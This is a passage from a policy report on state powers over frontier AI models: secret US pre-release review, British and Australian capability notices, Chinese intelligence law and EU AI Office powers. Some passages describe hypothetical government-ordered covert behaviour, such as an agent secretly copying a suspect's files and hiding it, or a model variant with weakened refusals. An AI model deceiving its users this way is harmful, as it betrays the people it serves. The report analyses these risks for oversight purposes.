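On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

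The order also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will use it early. The access period comes before release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Read literally, the order could make outside evaluators wait too. The September request to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them is consistent with this reading.

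Trump stated in the order that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces this language to a dispute over an earlier draft, which gave the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some objectors feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice.

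The disclaimer gives developers limited protection. It restricts what officials can do under that section but does not affect their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also creates no enforceable rights. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company cannot insist on learning why the NSA designated its model.

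### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would receive the details. A day earlier, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) had pointed out that Trump's order classified the benchmark and threshold but not the framework.

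Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. Developers should submit models that are almost ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration then review them in high-security environments with detailed access records.

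One reported rule would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, although it could mean government employees. If Nolan is right, embedded evaluators might also lose access for up to a month, when the model is nearly finished.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The government would have little to gain from early access to a foreign open model, because it can download the finished version. But the exemption means the framework does not delay the release of the Chinese open models that worry many officials.

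On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026) stressed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important records.

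On 30 October the government refused to release any of its 30 records on the framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of these records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to classified information, so officials now treat at least part of the framework as classified.

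The government also relied on an exemption that covers internal advice and presidential communications. The claim about internal advice looks weak because the framework was finished, courts generally expect agencies to disclose the rules they apply, and officials had already shown these rules to companies. A claim about presidential communications would be stronger, since it can cover final documents. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments by early November.

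The list includes 28 records, mostly emails, sent to developers to tell them which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before release. The government drew the names from customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that, in the voluntary process, developers proposed partners and officials approved them, which seems inconsistent with the White House's claim in July that companies alone decided the scope of their releases. The earliest record is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, although the list does not name the model.

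### What CAISI tests and what it can publish

CAISI was testing models before Trump signed the order. Since 2024, it and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. It focuses on national security threats, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

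CAISI used to publish some of its results. In September 2025, for example, it released a comparison of Chinese and American models, which found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. The Commerce Department does not appear to have released the full terms of CAISI's agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how far a developer can restrict a report about its own model.

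For now, the administration imposes the tighter restriction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The tests continued. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

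CAISI still had not resumed publishing in November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan to transfer three senior officials there.

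Critics worry that the White House could soften findings that embarrass technology companies. Supporters of the move hope it will bring CAISI more influence and money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. CAISI's influence is weak because no official or developer has to act on its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but outsiders would not know about a change if CAISI published nothing.

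### Secrecy and fairness

When a benchmark is public, outside researchers can repeat the test and look for mistakes that the testers missed. Testers may underrate a model because they use it badly, or overrate it because it has already seen similar tasks in training. Few people can check the NSA's benchmark this way, and a developer that disagrees with the result has no right to an explanation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep even the framework private "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

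The best defence of secrecy is that publication would help attackers and allow developers to cheat. The test tasks may be based on real attacks or unfixed weaknesses. An exact threshold could also show a foreign hacking group which models are worth stealing. Tillipman criticises the order but agrees that the government should keep its test questions and scoring rules confidential.

This argument is much weaker for a general description of the threshold. OpenAI already publishes one for its own models in its Preparedness Framework, which defines "critical" hacking ability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Such a definition gives attackers little help but lets outsiders judge whether the standard is sensible. Publishing the rules on deadlines, who reviews a model and how a developer can object would help attackers even less. Tillipman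 suggests publishing a common method, letting accredited outsiders run secure tests and keeping the details of threats in a classified annex.

Smaller developers also object that the process favours large ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent the White House joint comments. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they won a concession that lets developers keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the draft.

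Forlini reports that several smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the exclusion was only partial. Officials could also argue that few companies can build a model powerful enough to qualify. It is unclear whether the exemption for open models helps or hurts their makers. They avoid a possible month's delay, but customers may prefer closed models that they think the government has approved. Smaller companies have a stronger complaint, which is that they cannot plan for a threshold or rules they have never seen.

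### When the government is also the customer

Tillipman argues that the government can make the framework compulsory through its own purchases, without a licensing law. An agency could refuse to buy models that had not gone through the review, or give higher scores to bids that used reviewed models. She expects the preference to come first and later become a requirement.

One precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical condition of selling to them. Congress later wrote it into law. Contract terms can also affect companies that never deal with the government directly. For example, the Energy Department's rules on "unbiased" AI apply to subcontractors at every level, so a developer may have to accept them to keep a customer that does work for the department.

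A developer also gains little by refusing the review, because the order does not stop the NSA from designating a model whose developer never volunteered. The termination rule in NSPM-11 and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic both support Tillipman's argument.

But so far her argument is mainly a prediction. When officials presented the framework in August, they had not confirmed any link to federal contracts or funding. No agency is publicly known to have required the review in a contract, and no developer is known to have lost work for refusing it. Companies also have other reasons to take part, since they can influence the rules and a voluntary scheme may help them avoid the stricter law that some members of Congress want.

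The framework therefore still pressures developers but does not compel them. A developer with few federal customers could probably refuse without much immediate consequence, while one that depends on them has much less choice. An agency could make compliance compulsory by adding a single sentence to a contract, and a company challenging that sentence might still be unable to see the classified standard it is based on.

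## Technical capability notices in the United Kingdom and Australia

Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI left open whether an American court can make a company write new software for investigators. Britain passed a law later that year that gives ministers a similar power outright, and Australia followed in 2018. Under both laws, the government can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to build or keep the technical means of helping with surveillance, and can forbid the company to tell anyone about it. Neither government is publicly known to have given one to an AI developer, so the best guide to how the power works is the notice that Britain gave Apple in 2025.

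### The three British notices

The British powers are in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament amended in 2024. A technical capability notice makes sure that a telecommunications operator "has the capability to provide any assistance" that a later warrant might require, but it does not itself authorise surveillance. The minister must choose the obligations from a list in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, which includes duties to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" equipment and systems. A notice can also require a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied.

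A national security notice is much vaguer. The minister can use it to order an operator in the United Kingdom to take "such specified steps as the Secretary of State considers necessary" for national security. These steps can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". The minister may not use the notice mainly to obtain something that needs a warrant.

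The third notice dates from 2024 and requires a company to warn the government before changing a product. Ministers can give it only to a company that has already helped with a warrant or a similar demand, and only for kinds of change listed in regulations. The company must report its plans a reasonable time before carrying them out. In a policy paper on the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, the government said that this gives officials time to protect their existing access and gives ministers no power to intervene in the change. That is true of this notice alone, but a minister who learns that a company plans to encrypt its customers' data can then start work on a technical capability notice.

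### From the minister's decision to enforcement

Before giving a technical capability notice, the minister (in practice the Home Secretary) must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. The minister must then conclude that the notice is necessary and its demands proportionate.

A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the decision. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, asking whether the minister's conclusions were lawful and reasonable, not whether the commissioner would have reached the same ones. The commissioner must take enough care to protect privacy, but the Act gives the company no right to address the commissioner at this stage. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads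 the judicial commissioners, to decide. National security notices need the same approval, but imposing the duty to report product changes does not.

A company that objects to a technical capability or national security notice can refer it back to the minister. A board of technical advisers then examines feasibility and cost, a judicial commissioner examines proportionality, and both must let the company give evidence. The minister can cancel the notice but needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to change or confirm it. If the company still objects, it can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

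The company need not comply with the disputed part of a notice during the review. Since 2024, however, it has been forbidden to change the affected service in any way that would reduce its ability to help investigators. This stops a company from encrypting everything while officials consider its objection, but it could also delay a security repair. If an outside tester found a flaw and the fix would reduce the government's access, the company would have to leave the flaw in place until the review ended, and could not explain why.

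Neither the company nor any person "employed or engaged for the purposes of" its business may disclose "the existence or contents of the notice" without the minister's permission. The clause has no exception for lawyers, evaluators or foreign regulators, and no end date. The notice itself lapses after two years unless the minister, with a commissioner's approval, renews it or extends its demands. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *UK's Investigatory Powers Act could negatively impact cybersecurity* argues that companies should at least be able to publish how many notices they receive.

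The minister enforces both the notice and the ban by asking a civil court for an injunction. A company that disobeys the injunction is in contempt of court and can face heavy fines. A technical capability notice can require a foreign company to act outside Britain, but British courts can enforce it against a company abroad only if it relates to intercepting communications or obtaining records about them. They cannot enforce a notice against a company abroad if it relates to "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking a device. A national security notice has no force abroad.

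### The notice to Apple

The Home Office gave Apple its first notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even with a warrant. Court papers indicate that the notice covered customers anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove the protection where this was "reasonably practicable".

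The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February 2025. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing it. The withdrawal could satisfy a notice limited to British users, because Apple holds the keys under its standard setting and can answer a warrant. It would not satisfy a notice covering customers worldwide, because customers elsewhere could still turn the setting on.

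Apple challenged the notice before the tribunal. The Home Office wanted the existence of the case kept secret and the case left off the daily list of hearings. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), published on 7 April, the tribunal refused to hide who the parties were or what the case was about. The government could still decline to say whether a notice existed.

American officials objected because the notice could expose Americans' data. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September for British users only. Apple and the Home Office agreed to end the first case in October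 because of a "change in circumstances", and Apple brought a second case in July 2026.

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that, according to Apple, the British government had let the company brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The ban therefore limited what Apple could tell the lawmakers who oversee American surveillance. An AI developer under a similar notice would need the British government's permission to tell an American evaluator about it.

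### Why the tribunal confirmed that the notice exists

British governments usually "neither confirm nor deny" secret operations. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains why they try to do so consistently. If officials denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones. Confirming a notice could also show criminals which services to avoid.

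On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) rejected this argument for the Apple notice and confirmed that the company had received one. Keenan and Basri say this was the first time a British court or tribunal had confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

Judges normally accept a minister's assessment of national security unless it is irrational or otherwise breaches public law. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains why this one failed. The Home Secretary's witness said that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, yet The Times and the Financial Times had cited government sources. The Home Office said it had looked into these reports and identified no source, but gave no details of its inquiry. It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures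 of April 2025 had caused harm. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order (Stanciuc, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026).

The ruling would therefore be of little use to a company whose notice had never leaked. It also leaves the contents of Apple's notice secret. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the tribunal agreed that publishing them in full would damage national security. It will decide which details to release after the two sides exchange evidence. Part of the September hearing took place without Apple, and a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal presented the arguments that supported Apple's interests.

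A freedom of information request had failed earlier in the year. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the information regulator's February decision, allowed the Home Office to refuse to say whether it held information about the notice. The decision relied on an exemption for material connected with the security agencies, which applies without proof of harm. The tribunal could examine the government's evidence in a way the regulator did not need to.

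The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, together with a claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The government replies that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car and that online data should be no different. It says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain help it has given for years. As of 21 November, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Apple says existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but has set no deadline.

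### Could a British notice reach an AI developer or an evaluator?

A developer that offers a chatbot in Britain probably counts as a telecommunications operator. The Act covers any service that helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. It defines communications to include signals "between a person and a thing", which fits a person typing to a model. The argument that a chatbot is not a communication service is therefore much weaker in Britain than in the United States. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) calls the definitions "intentionally broad" and says they cover cloud-based services. It adds that app and website providers count only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service, which leaves a developer some room to object. A minister can also give a notice to a company that plans to become an operator,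 so a developer could receive one before launching a product.

Since 2024 the minister has also been able to give one operator a notice to ensure that another operator can help. A data centre's owner might therefore receive a notice about a developer's service. Without the minister's permission, the owner could not tell the developer, and neither the developer nor its evaluator would know that the system had changed.

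A technical capability notice is much better suited to obtaining communications than to changing how a model behaves. It could require a developer to maintain the ability to copy a suspect's prompts, or to avoid encryption that would block investigators' access. A government could not use one to force a developer to make its model more helpful with weapons research, because that would not help anyone carry out a surveillance warrant.

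AI agents make the line harder to draw. Suppose an agent runs on a suspect's computer with permission to read files, and the police have a warrant to hack the machine. The easiest method might be for the developer to make the agent copy the files and hide that it had done so. A technical capability notice could arguably require the developer to maintain the ability to do this. Doing so would change how the agent behaves, but only towards a few users. British courts could enforce such a notice against a developer in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not against one based abroad.

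A national security notice is more likely to cover changes to a model's behaviour, because its wording does not depend on a warrant. Supplying GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, with a version of a model that refuses fewer requests would arguably be a service that makes the agency's work more effective. The developer could reply that Parliament was legislating about communications and that a minister should not use the Act to redesign a general-purpose product. A judicial commissioner would still have to find that the minister could reasonably consider the notice necessary and proportionate. No published ruling settles whether a notice can be used this way.

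Evaluators seldom offer the public a communications service, but they may still count as operators, because the definition also includes anyone who controls a system in Britain that exists to transmit communications. Read literally, this could cover an evaluator with an email server in its London office. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exempt operators that serve no more than 10,000 people, and do not intend to serve more, from the duties to prepare for interception and hacking. This exemption protects most evaluators from the heaviest demands in a technical capability notice. The regulations do not limit national security notices, so a minister could in theory use one to make an evaluator in Britain assist an intelligence agency.

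The more realistic danger for an evaluator is the ban on disclosure. If an embedded evaluator discovers the notice in internal records, whether the ban applies to it depends on whether its staff are people "engaged for the purposes of" the developer's business. A paid evaluator such as Accenture would find it hard to deny this. METR, which works unpaid, could argue that its purpose is to inform the public, but it would still risk an injunction, and its source inside the company would be breaking the ban.

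### What UK AISI can and cannot insist on

The UK government can influence its own evaluator, UK AISI, without issuing a notice. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants who answer to ministers. No statute fixes its duties, guarantees its budget or protects its director from dismissal. In February 2025, without needing Parliament's approval, ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and narrowed its focus towards crime and national security.

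The institute also has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. It depends on voluntary agreements, and its exclusion from early testing of Mythos 5.1 showed that these do not guarantee access. By contrast, the judicial commissioners have statutory powers, and a minister cannot give a technical capability notice without their approval.

This arrangement affects all three parts of the institute's independence. Developers control its access, and ministers can influence what it studies and publishes. Its published progress towards a jailbreak of Fable 5 is good evidence that its staff can reach their own judgements, but that finding did not embarrass the British government. The institute would find it harder to publish criticism of a developer whose investment the same department was trying to attract, or of a model that British agencies already used. Nobody has shown that ministers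 have suppressed such a finding.

Being inside government lets the institute use classified information about threats and work with GCHQ in a way that few private evaluators can. The Home Secretary could also let a developer that received a technical capability notice tell the institute, though she would have no duty to do so. The institute could then take the notice into account in its tests, but its staff would be barred from revealing it, so readers of its public report could not tell whether it had known about a notice. Civil servants can go to prison under the Official Secrets Act for damaging disclosures about defence, intelligence or relations with other countries.

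### Australia's three kinds of request

In December 2018, Australia passed the law usually called the Assistance and Access Act. The government argued that encryption was affecting nine out of ten priority cases at ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The Act created three instruments.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it asks for | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of an intelligence agency or police force | Help of any listed kind, including new capabilities | No |
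| Technical assistance notice | The head of ASIO or a police force | Help the company can already give | Yes |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | A new capability to help | Yes |

No judge has to approve any of Australia's three types of request or notice, which is the main difference from Britain. Agencies still need a warrant for surveillance that would otherwise require one. Before giving a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former senior judge, and the Attorney-General must consider their report but need not follow it. In 2020 James Renwick, then the official reviewer of Australia's security laws, concluded that the powers were necessary but recommended that an independent body approve the compulsory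 notices.

A company that ignores a compulsory notice faces a civil penalty, which was about A$10 million when the law passed and rises with inflation. A foreign company has a defence if complying abroad would break local law.

In Australia, revealing a notice or a voluntary request is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An Australian company can therefore refuse a request but cannot freely tell the public that it did. The law has exceptions for obtaining legal advice and for informing official watchdogs. Companies may also publish the total number of requests and notices they received over a period of at least six months. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wants something similar in Britain.

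The Australian government publishes yearly counts of the requests and notices issued by police and other law enforcement agencies. These agencies made seven voluntary requests in 2018–19, when the law was in force for only part of the year, and 11 in 2019–20. They issued no compulsory notices in either year. The numbers later grew but remained small compared with the thousands of national security letters the FBI issues each year. The counts suggest that companies usually cooperate, but not whether the threat of a notice persuaded them. They also exclude ASIO and the other intelligence agencies, so the public does not know the total.

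### The ban on a "systemic weakness"

Australian agencies may not make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection or stop it from repairing one. Britain's freeze on changes during a review lacks the second safeguard. Australian law defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a "whole class of technology", and excludes a weakness aimed at technology connected with a particular person. Even a targeted weakness must not be likely to endanger the security of anyone else's information. Under a separate rule, the Attorney-General may not use a capability notice to make a company build a new means of removing encryption.

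As written, this would probably have blocked Britain's first order to Apple, which covered customers worldwide. Technology companies have complained that the term "whole class of technology" is unclear. It could mean all smartphones, one company's phones or a single model. The rule protecting other people's information gives users more certainty because it depends on the likely harm rather than on how officials classify the product.

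A chatbot developer with even one user in Australia almost certainly falls under this law. It covers anyone who provides an "electronic service", which includes a service that lets people obtain text or other material over the internet, and anyone who develops software for such a service. This definition fits chatbot developers more clearly than the British one does. An evaluator might also be covered if it builds testing software for a developer or does work incidental to running the service.

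The law could also affect how a model behaves, because agencies can ask a company to modify a feature of its service or substitute one service for another. With a suitable warrant, the police could ask a developer to move one suspect's account to a version of the model that keeps conversations the ordinary version deletes. They might also want the model to keep a suspect talking when it would normally end the conversation. An evaluator testing the service through ordinary accounts would not see the modified version.

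The ban on systemic weaknesses may not protect a model's other safeguards. It applies to "electronic protection", which legally includes authentication and encryption. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is hard to describe in those terms, so an order to weaken that training might fall outside the ban. The order would still have to serve national security or the investigation of a serious crime, and be reasonable and proportionate. An agency could justify such an order much more easily for one suspect's account than for every user.

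The secrecy offence extends to a recipient's contractors and their employees. An embedded evaluator paid by a developer would probably be a contractor, but an unpaid one could argue that it performs no service for the company. If the offence applied, the evaluator could take its concerns to a government watchdog, such as the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, but could be prosecuted for publishing them in a report.

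## Intelligence duties in China and national security exemptions in the European Union

British and Australian notices each name a company and the help it must give. Chinese law instead has a general requirement that every organisation and citizen help the intelligence agencies and keep that help secret. In the European Union, the AI Act gives the European Commission public powers to inspect AI models but leaves national security to the 27 member states, which each have their own law on secret orders.

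### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and assist intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require "necessary" help from organisations and citizens. These agencies are the state security bodies and the intelligence arms of the police and the armed forces.

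Officers with the right papers can enter restricted premises, question staff and examine or take files. They can also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return, with compensation for any losses. The law does not require a judge to approve any of these steps. It sets no end date for the secrecy and does not name anyone a company may tell, such as a lawyer or an evaluator.

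Anyone who obstructs intelligence officers faces a warning or up to 15 days in detention, and the intelligence agency can recommend that their employer dismiss them. Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries similar penalties. In serious cases prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and obstructing state security officers can lead to up to three years in prison. A company may report officers who exceed their powers, but the law gives it no procedure like the one Apple had in Britain for contesting a demand before complying.

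The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) imposes a similar duty to assist and to keep state secrets. According to *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, China's 2017 intelligence law partly wrote down what the agencies already did. If so, the agencies did not depend on it to get help from companies.

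### The dispute over how far the duty reaches

Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, argued in 2017 that the law moved China's security legislation from defence to offence. Earlier laws mostly concerned catching spies and protecting secrets, while this one lets agencies demand help with their own operations. Elly Rostoum takes a similarly broad view in a commentary for CEPA, a US think tank, writing that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, cannot legally resist defence work or attach conditions to it.

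Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, has defended a much narrower reading. In 2018 it gave US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm's lawyers said that no Chinese law lets the agencies make a manufacturer plant back doors in its equipment, and that the intelligence law does not govern Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law at Yale, also thinks foreigners read too much into Article 7. He stresses that any help must be "in accordance with the law" and that the statute sets no specific penalty for merely declining to give it.

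Donald Clarke, a professor of Chinese law, replied that Zhong Lun's lawyers had answered the wrong question. A limit in a statute protects a company only if the company can enforce it, and Chinese courts do not act independently of the Communist Party on matters the Party considers important. Daum agrees that officials can pressure a company in other ways, whatever the intelligence law says.

The narrow reading is closer to the text, but Clarke's point matters more to an evaluator. A developer in Hangzhou needs licences, government customers and the goodwill of local officials, so it has strong reasons to comply with a demand it might lawfully resist. No published case appears to show the authorities punishing a company under this law for refusing to help. That could mean companies always agree or the agencies rarely ask.

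The law's reach abroad is also unclear. Article 10 authorises the agencies to work "at home and abroad", and Article 7 contains no territorial limit. A subsidiary registered in Singapore may not count as a Chinese organisation, but officials can give instructions to its parent company in China. On its wording, Article 7 covers a Chinese citizen who works for an evaluator in London. Chinese agencies cannot enforce it there, though they could put pressure on the person's relatives in China. Being subject to the duty is not evidence that a person has helped the agencies. An evaluator can reduce the risk by limiting how many staff of any nationality see its most sensitive material.

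### Data and state secrets

China's Data Security Law of 2021 restricts what a company may tell foreign governments. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. A company that breaks this rule faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its licence if the consequences are serious. Other countries have similar restrictions. A French law of 1968, for example, forbids people to give foreign authorities commercial or technical documents as evidence outside the channels set by treaty.

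Article 36 would not stop a developer from sharing data with METR or Apollo Research, which are private bodies. It probably does not apply to UK AISI either, because the institute has no enforcement powers. It probably applies to the European AI Office, though, because Chinese officials normally use "law enforcement" to mean regulators as well as police.

A separate rule covers "important data", whose loss could harm national security or the economy. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends such data to anyone abroad, including a private evaluator. Rules from March 2024 let a company assume that its data is not "important" unless officials have said otherwise, either directly to the company or in a published notice.

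The State Secrets Law poses a greater danger to the people involved. It covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, and normally keeps the most sensitive information secret for up to 30 years. Under the revised version, which took effect on 1 May 2024, government bodies must protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. They must also protect data that becomes secret only when combined. An evaluator similarly combines data when it turns hundreds of harmless test results into a profile of what a model can attack.

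Under China's criminal law, giving state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and up to life in grave cases. People cannot always tell in advance what is secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years over the sale of a database on China's oil industry. According to his lawyer, officials classified the database only after the sale.

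### Foreign evaluation of Chinese models

None of these laws bans foreigners from testing a Chinese model, and some Chinese developers have accepted outside scrutiny. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the safety commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024. In 2025, DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review at the journal *Nature* and added safety information after reviewers asked for it.

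Embedded evaluation would be much harder. Officials could require the developer to describe the evaluator's tests or hand over its records, and the developer could not lawfully warn the evaluator. The evaluator might also unknowingly collect something secret. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five of its Chinese staff. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for doing research without approval. A cautious developer would therefore ask officials before inviting foreign testers, which would give the officials a say in what the testers could examine.

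Outsiders can avoid most of these problems by running a downloadable model on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the Chinese government sees the tests and no official can withdraw the copy. They can repeat an experiment thousands of times, retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them, or study its internal signals as it runs.

In one such test, reported in November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike gave a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 ordinary programming tasks and found serious security flaws in 19% of the code it wrote. When the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. They could not tell why, but thought it more likely that training on political topics had caused this by accident than that DeepSeek had planned it. Finding out would require DeepSeek's internal records.

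Those records also cover the training data, unreleased models and how the company handles customers' conversations, none of which an outsider can learn from the weights. The hosted version of a model may differ from the downloadable one, and some leading Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, have never been free to download.

### What the European AI Office can demand

Chinese developers are free to refuse foreign evaluators access to their models, but the European Commission can require it. The rules that its AI Office enforces apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. In spring 2026, while Anthropic was still deciding whether to give the EU access to Mythos, a Commission spokesman said that the office would obtain it "if needed" once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Those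 powers began on 2 August. If the US export order of June had still been in force then, the Commission might have demanded access that US law forbade Anthropic to give.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's powers escalate. The office first asks a developer for documents and information. It can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating an EU-wide risk. It can then require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the AI Act sets the same 3% maximum for those refusals.

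| Power | In force since | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 2 August 2026 | Requests to several developers |
| Evaluate a model, with or without outside experts | 2 August 2026, with detailed rules from 10 August | None |
| Require fixes, restriction or withdrawal | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Fine a developer | 2 August 2026 | None |

A law passed this year delayed the Act's main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the law did not change these powers. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

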